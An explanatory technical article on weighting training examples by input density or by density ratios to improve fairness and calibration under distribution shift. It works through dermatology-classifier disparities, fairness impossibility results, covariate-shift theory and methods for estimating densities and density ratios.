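# Weighting training examples by input density for fairness and calibration under distribution shift

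## What is density weighting, and what is it meant to fix?

Density weighting is a family of machine learning methods that give some training examples more influence than others, according to how many similar examples the training set contains. Developers collect data where it is easy to get, so the training set usually has many examples of some kinds of people and cases and few of others. The population the model is later used on may also have a different mix. Density weighting is meant to correct both problems using the labelled data already available. The idea comes from importance sampling, a statistical technique from around 1950 for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes its later uses, which include adapting models to changed populations and making their treatment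 of groups more even.

### A skin-cancer classifier in a new clinic

Image classifiers for skin cancer can perform much worse on new images than on their original test images. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy result, and tested three existing classifiers on them. Two of these, DeepDerm and a model built on the public HAM10000 image collection, had learned mostly from images of white patients. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing. DeepDerm's AUC fell from 0.88 on its original test images to 0.56 on the Stanford images, and the HAM10000 model's fell from 0.92 to 0.67.

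The losses were larger on dark skin. Dermatologists grade skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). One classifier's AUC was 0.61 on types I and II and 0.50 on types V and VI, and the other's was 0.72 and 0.57. At the decision threshold that suited its original data, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Gaps in other studies tend to be smaller. Tjiu and Lu (2025) pooled six studies in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* and found an AUC of 0.89 on types I to III and 0.82 on types IV to VI.

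Daneshjou and colleagues then retrained DeepDerm with methods designed for robustness, on the same kind of data as before, but this did not narrow the gap. Further training on the new, diverse images closed it, raising DeepDerm's AUC to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark. Density weighting may also fail to close such gaps, because it too uses only the old data.

### Weights, density and shift

Ordinary training searches for the model h with the lowest average loss, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction for an input x departs from the true outcome y. Weighted training multiplies each example's loss by a weight w before averaging:

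L = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An example with weight 5 counts as much as five identical copies would, and one with weight 0 is ignored. Nothing else about the training changes.

In density weighting, w depends on *input density*, which is how concentrated the training data are around a given input, in a stated set of features. A *sparse region* is a part of the input space where the density is low. Whether an input lies in a sparse region depends on the features chosen. A photograph of an ordinary mole on very dark skin lies in a sparse region if the feature is skin tone, but in a dense one if the feature is lesion shape. Many methods measure density in a *representation*, the list of numbers that some layer of a neural network computes from the image. One advantage is that this requires no record of group membership, and such records are often missing. The review *Artificial Intelligence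 in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites a count in which only 2.1% of the images in skin datasets had a skin-type label.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome given the input does not. For example, a model trained at one clinic might be used at another with more dark-skinned patients. This is a covariate shift if identical photographs from the two clinics have the same chance of showing a cancer. That condition can easily fail. If fungal infections are rare in the first clinic and common in the second, the same ambiguous red patch is more likely to be fungal in the second. In *label shift*, the frequencies of the outcomes change but each outcome keeps its usual appearance.

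### Two kinds of weight

An *inverse-density weight* increases as the density of training data around an example decreases. It is meant to give even coverage, so that every region of inputs influences the fitted model, however few examples lie there. Developers can use it without knowing anything about the population the model will serve.

A *density-ratio weight* is the deployment density at an input, q(x), divided by the training density, p(x). Weighting training examples by this ratio makes the training set resemble the deployment population. This requires at least a sample of inputs from that population, but not their outcomes. Under covariate shift, the average weighted loss on training data equals, in expectation, the average loss in deployment.

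The two can have opposite effects. Suppose a training set has 900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and the only feature is whether the skin is light or dark. The table gives the weights, scaled to average 1.

| Weighting | Weight, light skin | Weight, dark skin | Dark skin's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Inverse density | 0.56 | 5 | 50% | 360 |
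| Density ratio, clinic with 40% dark skin | 0.67 | 4 | 40% | 500 |
| Density ratio, clinic with 5% dark skin | 1.06 | 0.5 | 5% | 973 |

In the last row, the density ratio halves the scarcer group's influence because such patients are even rarer in the clinic than in the training set. A developer who wants good average results in that clinic would accept this, but one who worries about the 5% would not.

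Weighting reduces statistical precision. The last column gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision, usually computed as (Σw)² / Σw². With inverse-density weights, the 1,000 images give only as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones, because 100 of the images carry half the total weight.

Inverse-density weights are density-ratio weights for an imaginary population spread evenly over the feature space. What counts as "evenly" depends on the choice of features and scale, so people spread evenly over one measure of skin tone will cluster on another. A developer who uses these weights has therefore implicitly chosen a target population.

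Actual methods often depart from the textbook forms. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, measured how far the skin tones in each image lie from those of a typical training image, estimated the density f of these distances d, and set the weight to

w(d) = 1 − (f(d) − min f) / (max f − min f)

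The weight w ranges from 1 where the data are sparsest to 0 where they are densest, so the most typical images contribute nothing to the loss. Dividing by the density would still give them some weight. Because w depends only on distance from the typical image, an unusually pale image and an unusually dark one at the same distance get the same weight.

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and Stanford, tests a method closely related to density-ratio weighting. The researchers moved a skin-condition model to 22 Californian clinics and resampled its training cases so that the mix of 11 disease categories matched the clinics'. Resampling serves the same purpose as weighting here, but it matches outcomes instead of inputs, so it corrects for label shift. On clinicians' photographs,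 adjusting the finished model's scores to the new disease mix raised the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the model's top three from 73% to 77%. Retraining on the matched data brought it to 78%, and adding cases from the clinics, chosen to favour conditions that the training data lacked, brought it to 84%.

### Measures of fairness and calibration

Whether weights have "worked" depends on the yardstick, and there are several.

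The *accuracy gap* is the difference in accuracy between two groups or, when there are more than two, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy of any group. A developer can shrink the gap without raising worst-group accuracy by making the model less accurate for everyone else.

*Demographic parity* holds when the model makes positive decisions at the same rate in every group. This is a natural requirement in hiring but an odd one in cancer screening, where the disease may be more common in one group. *Equalised odds* requires equal rates only among people with the same true outcome. In screening, the model should flag people with cancer at the same rate in every group, and likewise for people without cancer. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats these two as the standard measures of group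 fairness. *Separation* extends equalised odds to cover scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. It requires that, given the true outcome, the prediction carry no information about the group.

All of these measures depend on how the groups are defined. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that one network had an equalised-odds gap of 26 percentage points with skin tones sorted into three groups, and 38 points with six.

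*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of the cases to which a model gives 70%, 70% should turn out true. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |frequency(b) − confidence(b)|

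A model can have a low ECE and still be miscalibrated for a subgroup. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability of malignancy to each of a large set of lesions, 90% of them on light skin. If 72% of the lesions on light skin and 52% of those on dark skin are malignant, the overall frequency is 70% and the ECE is zero, but the model overstates the risk for dark-skinned patients by 18 points. In a clinic where half of such lesions are on dark skin, the overall frequency falls to 62% and the ECE rises to 8 points, although only the mix of skin tones has changed. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a search for subgroups whose risk a melanoma classifier over- or underestimates. Sparse regions of the input space are especially suspect because neural networks are often overconfident there.

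### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In general, no method, including weighting, can achieve both calibration within every group and equal error rates between groups if the groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of people who truly have the condition.

Suppose a model gives each lesion either a 60% or a 10% chance of being cancer, and doctors biopsy every patient with the high score. The model is perfectly calibrated in both of two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, 350 patients have cancer; in group B, 150 do. For the scores to be right on average in each group, 500 patients in A must get the high score, but only 100 in B.

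| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score: with cancer / without | 300 / 200 | 60 / 40 |
| Low score: with cancer / without | 50 / 450 | 90 / 810 |
| Cancers missed | 50 of 350 (14%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 200 of 650 (31%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |

A score of 60% means the same thing for everyone, and yet the model misses most of the cancers in B and few of those in A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind this. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who have the condition, FPR for the share of healthy people flagged, and FNR for the share of true cases missed. Then

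FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

PPV is 60% in both groups, so only FNR and p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. The value of p/(1 − p) is about three times as large in A as in B. If the model missed the same share of cancers in both groups, it would have to flag about three times as large a share of healthy patients in A as in B.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Defenders replied that the score was equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims held in the data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

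Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores with any number of levels. They considered calibration within each group and equal average scores across groups among people with the same true outcome. Both can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and both can nearly hold only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem covers any way of computing scores, including training with density weights. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that making predictions worse for a group can sometimes lower its false positive rate, so more equal error rates are not always an improvement.

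### Sparse regions and disadvantaged groups

Much of the appeal of density weighting rests on the assumption that the people a model serves badly are those underrepresented in its training data. How far this holds is an empirical question, because a disadvantaged group does not necessarily fall in a sparse region of the input space.

In the baseline results of Paxton and colleagues, accuracy did not consistently fall as skin types became rarer. They trained their classifiers on HAM10000, where the lightest skin type is by far the most common. A standard network, ResNet-50, was right on 84% of the 1,585 images of that type, and on 90% to 93% of images of the next three types, which had 223, 100 and 56 images. It was right on only one of the four images of the darkest type, but four images are too few to support a conclusion. By F1 score, which penalises a model for neglecting rare diagnoses,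 the lightest type does better than the next two, so the smaller groups may have contained more of the easy, common lesions. There were also sparse regions inside the majority group. Among the lightest-skinned patients, the researchers estimated that ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 20% between the more common tones and the very palest.

A model can also do worse on a group for reasons other than scarce data. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* describes two skin cancer models trained on equal numbers of images, one on Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 and the other on types 4 and 5. The sample was small, but the model for darker skin still did worse, perhaps because lesions on darker skin vary more and stand out less. Labels can also differ in quality. When Daneshjou and colleagues asked dermatologists to judge the Stanford photographs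 by eye, the dermatologists recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. A training set with labels of this kind has more errors in the sparse region, and giving that region extra weight also increases the influence of those errors.

Sometimes the sparse region that matters is a type of disease rather than a group of people. In the 22 clinics, Rikhye and colleagues found that the model's errors were associated with certain categories of disease, but found no association with age, sex or skin type. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of disease from that of skin tone. A network trained on skin cancers had a balanced accuracy (the average over diagnoses) of 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes and infections. The gap between skin tones on Daneshjou's images was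 0.10 to 0.18 across four networks, and its direction varied. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, while another network did worst on the darkest.

This result may not contradict the earlier study, because the procedures differed. Daneshjou and colleagues first tested the classifiers without retraining them. Kunwor and colleagues fitted a new final layer on part of the diverse image set before testing on the rest, which is a mild form of the retraining that had closed the gap in 2022. Their test groups were also small, at 55 to 77 images each. The drop on unfamiliar diseases is harder to dismiss, and weights computed from skin tone alone would not reduce it.

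## When does weighting by a density ratio correct for a changed population?

Density-ratio weights correct for a changed population if only the mix of inputs has changed and the training data cover every kind of input the model will be used on. Even then, the correction matters mainly for models that are too simple to fit every region of inputs, and it usually makes estimates less precise. Shimodaira (2000) gave the original analysis in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and work since 2023 has extended it to more flexible models.

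### Why the weighted loss equals the deployment loss

With p(x) and q(x) again as the training and deployment densities, and P(y | x) as the probability of outcome y given input x, the average loss of a model h in deployment is

Σₓ q(x) · Σ_y P(y | x) · ℓ(h(x), y)

with integrals in place of sums if the inputs are continuous. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) leaves the value unchanged:

Σₓ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · Σ_y P(y | x) · ℓ(h(x), y)

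This second expression is an average over the training population, with each example's loss multiplied by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A developer who knows the weights can therefore estimate a given model's deployment loss by averaging its weighted losses on labelled training examples.

The argument needs two conditions. The first is covariate shift, meaning that P(y | x) is the same in both populations. This condition is needed because the first expression uses the outcome probabilities of the deployment population, but the outcomes in the training examples follow those of the training population.

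The second condition is coverage, meaning that p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. If 10% of deployment patients are of a kind that never occurs in the training population, the weighted loss describes only the other 90%, because there are no training examples of the missing kind to weight. The correction is also unreliable when coverage is thin. If these patients make up 0.1% of the training population, their correct weight is 100, but a training set of 1,000 contains only one of them on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

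Developers often compute the ratio from a single feature, such as skin tone, instead of the whole image. This requires a stronger form of the first condition, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) state for groups in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. The groups' shares may change, but within each group the inputs and outcomes must keep the same joint distribution. Weights based on skin tone are therefore correct for a new clinic only if its dark-skinned patients have the same mix of lesions as the dark-skinned patients in the training set.

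### Why a flexible model may not need weights

Weights that depend only on the input do not change the right answer at that input. Take 100 near-identical photographs, 20 of which show a cancer. A weight of 5 makes them count as 500 photographs with 100 cancers, and the rate is still 20%. (Weights that also depend on the outcome would change the rate.)

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof for the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. At any input, a model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true probabilities are therefore the best prediction at each input, and so under any mix of inputs.

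A model is *well specified* if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities everywhere. With enough data, training such a model gives the same result with or without weights. A *misspecified* model cannot be right everywhere, so training trades errors in some regions against errors in others, and the weights determine which regions get priority.

### An example with two regions

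Suppose inputs fall into two regions, A and B. The outcome occurs in 20% of cases in A and 60% in B. Region A supplies 90% of the training data and B 10%, while the deployment population is split evenly. The density-ratio weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B.

Without weights, a model that can only predict one constant for everybody learns the average rate in the training data, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. With weights, it learns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, the true average rate in deployment. Its expected calibration error there is zero, yet it is wrong by 0.2 in each region. Without weights, the error was 0.04 in A and 0.36 in B. Weighting reduces the average squared distance from the true rates in deployment from 0.066 to 0.040, the best that any constant can achieve.

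A model with a separate prediction for each region learns 0.2 and 0.6 with or without weighting, and is correct in both populations. Its prediction for a region is the weighted average of the outcomes there, and all examples in the region have the same weight, so the weights cancel. In this example, predicting separately for each region removes all of the error, while weighting the simpler model removes only 39% of it.

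### The cost in precision

The formula for effective sample size comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each outcome has noise with variance σ², a weighted average of the outcomes has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An unweighted average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when m = (Σw)² / Σw², which is the effective sample size. The weights for the two regions are the same as the inverse-density weights in the earlier skin-tone example, so 1,000 examples again have an effective sample size of 360. The standard error of the constant prediction rises from 0.013 to 0.025, but weighting is still worthwhile here because it removes a bias of 0.16.

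In large samples, the loss of precision depends on the average squared weight (the second moment). *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) describes simple cases in which weighting fails, and proves guarantees for weights with no upper limit as long as their second moment is finite.

The second moment of the weights can be finite but still very large. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both populations, but its mean differs by μ standard deviations. The average squared weight is exp(μ²), so a shift of one standard deviation reduces 1,000 examples to an effective 368, and a shift of two reduces them to 18. For independent features, the average squared weights multiply. If each of 20 features shifts by only half a standard deviation, the effective sample size for the same 1,000 examples is about 7.

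Much of this loss may be avoidable, because many features that differ between populations are irrelevant to the outcome. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses weights computed in a representation that keeps all the information relevant to the outcome. For a fixed class of models built on that representation, even a misspecified one, the main term of the large-sample error is never larger with these weights than with weights computed from the full input, and can be smaller. If only one of the 20 features above matters, weighting by that feature alone leaves an effective sample size of 779. But it is hard to know which features are safe to drop, and if a dropped feature does affect the outcome, the first condition may fail.

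### Clipping, powers and relative ratios

Developers can also keep the same features and make the weights less extreme. There are three common ways:

- *Clipping* replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap.
- A *power* replaces the weight w with w^λ, for some λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives the full ratio and 0 gives no weighting.
- The *relative ratio* is q / ((1 − α)p + αq), for some α between 0 and 1. Its denominator blends the two densities, so no weight can exceed 1/α. Here 0 gives the full ratio and 1 gives no weighting.

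The table applies them to the constant model and 1,000 training examples.

| Weights | Weight in A | Weight in B | B's share of total weight | Prediction | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.24 | 1,000 |
| Full ratio | 0.56 | 5 | 50% | 0.40 | 360 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 29% | 0.31 | 723 |
| Power, λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 25% | 0.30 | 800 |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 21% | 0.28 | 889 |

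All three methods recover precision by fitting the model to a population somewhere between training and deployment, which biases a misspecified model. Clipping changes only the weights above the cap, so the bias comes from the regions that the training data underrepresent most. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 moves them all towards 1, so overrepresented regions also regain some influence. The relative ratio compresses large weights most strongly. In the example, each method gives B well under its 50% share of the deployment population, and each prediction is below 0.40. A well-specified model would not have this bias in large samples.

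Kimura and Hino describe a choice between the full ratio, which is unbiased but unstable in small samples, and more stable weights that introduce some bias. How small the sample must be for the more stable weights to do better depends on the problem. In the two-region example, the square root of the ratio gives a lower expected error than the full ratio only if there are fewer than about 40 training examples, four of them from B.

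Models with more parameters reach that point much later. Holstege and colleagues worked out the best weights for a linear regression in which two groups share the same slopes but have different baselines, while the model has only one baseline for both. Let t be the smaller group's share of the training data and s its share in deployment. The share of the total weight that minimises expected error is approximately

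(s + ηt) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n · g² · t(1 − t))

Here d is the number of features, g is the difference between the baselines, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With t = 10%, s = 50%, d = 100, and g² = σ², the best share is about 29% for 1,000 examples and 46% for 10,000. The full ratio would give 50% in both cases.

The same researchers then tuned the example weights for neural networks on held-out data, retraining only the last layer. They compared tuned with standard weights for five weighting methods on two image datasets and one text dataset. Tuning significantly improved accuracy (at the 10% level), on whichever measure they had tuned for, in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The gain exceeded 1% in five of them and reached 5.6% at most. The groups in these datasets combine the outcome with another attribute, so this was not a test of pure covariate shift, but extreme weights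 cause the same loss of precision under covariate shift.

A developer still has to choose λ, α or the cap, usually without labelled deployment data. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests candidate models on held-out training examples, favours the one that does best on the training population. Weighted cross-validation multiplies the held-out losses by the density ratio, which makes its estimate of the deployment loss almost unbiased, by the same identity as before. But because it uses the full ratio, the estimate is unstable in practice. Kimura and Hino also mention experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various estimates of the weighted loss were consistently too optimistic.

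Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, weight training examples by the density ratio raised to a power. They fit a linear model at each of several powers from 0 to 1 and average the fitted models, using an estimate of deployment error to set each model's share. In simulations with a misspecified model, the unweighted fit did well when data were few and noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell.

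They also predicted the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 from small samples of 2016 records. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same trial, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Method | Excess error, 50 training records (kg²) | Excess error, 200 training records (kg²) |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.0112 | 0.0009 |
| Full ratio | 0.0142 | 0.0010 |
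| Ratio clipped at its 90th percentile | 0.0142 | 0.0010 |
| Average over powers | 0.0103 | 0.0005 |

On these data, using no weights worked slightly better than using the full ratio, and clipping barely helped. The researchers had to estimate the ratio, so errors in the estimated weights may account for part of the result.

### Theory for well-specified and misspecified models

Shimodaira showed that, for a well-specified model and a large sample, no weighting gives a more precise fit than ordinary unweighted fitting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this result to finite samples above a certain size and to comparisons with every possible algorithm. Under fairly mild conditions, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case error of unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor, even if the density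 ratio has no upper limit.

Their error bound also shows how much a shift increases error. The bound is proportional to Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, where the matrix I_S measures how much information the training inputs give about each parameter, and I_T measures how much errors in each parameter matter in deployment. For a linear regression on d independent, normally distributed features whose joint mean moves by δ standard deviations, the trace is d + δ². With 10 features and a shift of two standard deviations, the trace is 14, compared with 10 for no shift. The corresponding constant for a fit weighted by the full density ratio is about 677, so weighting has no benefit here and would require about 48 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

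In the same paper, Ge and colleagues show that misspecified models call for weighting instead. Unweighted fitting can then converge to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data, while weighted fitting finds the best ones for the deployment population. They prove a finite-sample guarantee for the weighted fit if the density ratio is bounded, and construct a case in which no other method does substantially better. They also argue that today's very large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, which would make weights unnecessary for many of them.

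It is unclear how far that argument extends, because flexible models can be misspecified too. For example, a model that produces only smooth functions cannot exactly match an outcome probability that jumps at some threshold. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied misspecification in kernel ridge regression, a method that covers linear models, very flexible smooth curves and some idealised neural networks. As the data grow, the unweighted fit converges to the function in the model class that is closest to the truth on average over the training population, while density-ratio weighting makes that average run over the deployment population instead. If the class contains the true function, both fits converge to it.

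A misspecified model should therefore need weights less as it grows more flexible, because its best approximations for the two populations move closer together. This fits research cited by Gogolashvili and colleagues, which found that models with very many parameters tend to be more robust to covariate shift. It also suggests, as a rough test, that weighting has little to correct when a model's errors within each region are small compared with its errors from limited data.

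Whether the density ratio has an upper limit affects how quickly a weighted fit improves with more data. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the error bound of Gogolashvili and colleagues shrinks like n^(−1/2) if the ratio is bounded, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the ratio is unbounded, the bound shrinks more slowly as very large weights become more common. In the most extreme case their theorem covers, the rate is n^(−1/3) at best, and halving the bound takes at least eight times as much data. They proved that clipping the weights at a suitable threshold can improve the rate. Much of the earlier theory assumes a bounded ratio, although even two bell curves with the same spread and different means have an unbounded one. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) drops this assumption.

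The rule that well-specified models do best without weights also has exceptions. Ge and colleagues' result applies to models with a fixed list of parameters. They note that Ma, Pathak and Wainwright proved unweighted fitting suboptimal for some flexible kernel methods, whereas fitting with truncated ratios is optimal if the weights have a finite second moment. Developers may also use weights for reasons unrelated to a changed population. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that weights can improve error guarantees in regions where outcomes are less noisy or classes are easier to separate, though sparse regions may have neither property.

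### Shifts that the inputs do not explain

Weighting can make predictions worse if the probability of the outcome given the input also changes. Suppose that in the two-region example the outcome rate in B is 20% in deployment instead of 60%, which makes the average rate in deployment 20%. The unweighted constant model predicts 24%, which is nearly right, while the weighted one predicts 40%. The more flexible model is also wrong, since it still predicts 60% for everyone in B.

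Unlabelled deployment data do not reveal this, because the inputs look the same whether the rate in B is 20% or 60%. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, note that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Their method estimates a weight for each combination of input and outcome. It requires no assumption about the type of shift, but it needs at least weak information about outcomes in the deployment population, such as two small unlabelled samples with different, known proportions of positive cases.

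Real populations may often differ in ways that the recorded inputs do not explain. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, cite several studies in which results still varied considerably between sites after researchers had adjusted for participants' recorded characteristics. The remaining differences often had no consistent direction from one site to the next. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore model a new population in two steps. A systematic step changes the mix of some inputs, as when a hospital specialises in older patients. A random step then makes many small combinations of inputs and outcomes slightly more or less common.

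Under this model, full density-ratio weighting loses precision because it matches random differences in inputs as well as systematic ones, and it doesn't correct random changes in outcomes. Jin and Rothenhäusler use weights only for the systematic differences. For the random ones, they predict outcomes from the inputs in both populations and pool the predictions, relying less on the training population when the random differences are larger. They can estimate the size of these differences from inputs alone because they assume that the random changes affect inputs and outcomes to the same degree.

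On three multi-site datasets, this combination had a lower mean squared error than standard weighting methods. It also gave more reliable uncertainty intervals in cases where adjusting for inputs alone produced intervals that were too narrow. The task was to estimate the average outcome at a new site, which is easier than predicting individual cases. The researchers did not test whether this combination improves a trained classifier.

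## How are densities estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Simple counting methods estimate densities well when there are a few features and plenty of data, but they become inaccurate with many features. The neural networks used instead can assign high density to images unlike anything in their training data. The density ratio is often easier to estimate than the two densities separately, so many developers estimate it directly.

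### Estimating a density

The simplest estimators count the training examples near an input and divide by the volume searched. A *histogram* cuts the feature space into cells. With n training examples, the estimated density at x is

p̂(x) = (examples in the same cell as x) / (n · volume of the cell)

A *kernel density estimate* places a smooth bump K, such as a bell curve, on every training example and adds up the bumps:

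p̂(x) = 1/(n·hᵈ) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here d is the number of features and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. If h is too small, the estimate is a set of spikes; if it is too large, sparse regions blur into their denser neighbours. A *nearest-neighbour estimate* fixes the count and lets the volume vary. It finds the distance r from x to the k-th nearest training example and sets

p̂(x) = k / (n · V · rᵈ)

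where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

All three methods are least reliable where inverse-density weights are largest. If a histogram cell holds 400 examples on average, its density estimate has a typical error of 5%. If it holds four on average, the typical error is 50%, and that error carries over to the weight.

Extra features make this much worse. Dividing each of 20 features into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ cells, almost all of them empty. Kernel estimates have the same problem, because a bump wide enough to reach other examples is no longer local. The nearest-neighbour formula raises a distance to the power d, so in 100 dimensions a distance that is 10% too long makes the estimated density about 14,000 times too low.

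A *normalising flow* is a neural network that avoids counting. It learns an invertible function f that turns the training data into a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one with density p₀. The density of an input is then

log p̂(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. Training maximises the average of log p̂(x) over the training examples. The network must be invertible, output as many numbers as it receives, and have a determinant that is cheap to compute. Designers often meet these conditions with layers that leave half of the features unchanged and use them to compute a shift and a scale for the other half. Flows can handle whole images, but their densities have problems of their own.

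### Estimating a ratio

Tian lists several objections to computing density-ratio weights by estimating both densities and dividing. Dividing by a small density inflates any error, and the ratio may be much simpler than either density. If 20 independent features all have complicated distributions but only one of those distributions differs between the populations, the ratio depends on that feature alone.

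Estimating the two densities separately can still work if the developer discards very large ratios. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, proved this for estimating an average over the deployment population, such as the loss of a given model. If the true ratio rarely exceeds some bound B, the training density estimate must be about B times as accurate as the deployment density estimate, because the ratio divides by it.

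Four methods estimate the ratio directly from n training inputs xᵢ and m deployment inputs x′ⱼ.

**A classifier.** Pool the two samples and train a classifier to predict which one an input came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x in the pool came from deployment is

c(x) = m·q(x) / (m·q(x) + n·p(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) gives the odds, m·q(x) / (n·p(x)), and so

q(x)/p(x) = (n/m) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

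In the earlier skin-tone example, 100 of 1,000 training images show dark skin. If 400 of 1,000 deployment images do, c is 400/500 = 0.8 for dark skin, so the odds and the weight are both 4, as before. When c is near 1, small changes in it change the weight a lot. With samples of equal size, c = 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and c = 0.99 gives 99.

**Kernel mean matching.** This method looks for weights that make the training sample's averages equal the deployment sample's. Matching the average of x alone would align the means, and adding x² would align the variances too. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two inputs, in effect supplies an infinite list Φ(x) of such features. The method minimises

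‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢΦ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

subject to a cap on each weight and an average weight close to 1. For suitable kernels and unlimited data, only the true ratio achieves a perfect match.

**KLIEP** (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure). Write the ratio as a sum of bumps, ŵ(x) = Σ αᵣφᵣ(x), with no negative α. Then choose the α that maximise

Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ), subject to (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1

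This brings the reweighted training distribution ŵ·p as close as possible to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

**Least squares.** The average of (ŵ − w)² over the training population contains the unknown ratio w, but the average of ŵ·w over that population equals the average of ŵ over the deployment population, which the developer can estimate. With the same sum of bumps and a penalty λ on large coefficients, the solution is

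α̂ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

where H holds the training averages of φᵣφₛ and h the deployment averages of φᵣ. In the earlier two-region example, with one φ per region and no penalty, this gives the exact weights 0.56 and 5. A penalty of λ = 0.1 changes them to 0.5 and 2.5, so the penalty acts mostly on the larger weight, much as clipping would.

| Method | What it needs | What goes wrong with many features |
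|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Accurate probabilities, not only correct labels | It separates the samples almost perfectly, so nearly all training weights approach zero |
| Kernel mean matching | A kernel, its width and a cap | Most pairs of inputs are about equally far apart, so the kernel barely distinguishes them |
| KLIEP | A set of bumps, often centred on deployment inputs | Few training inputs lie near a bump, and those few take most of the weight |
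| Least squares | A set of bumps and a penalty | H is close to zero, so the penalty largely determines the answer |

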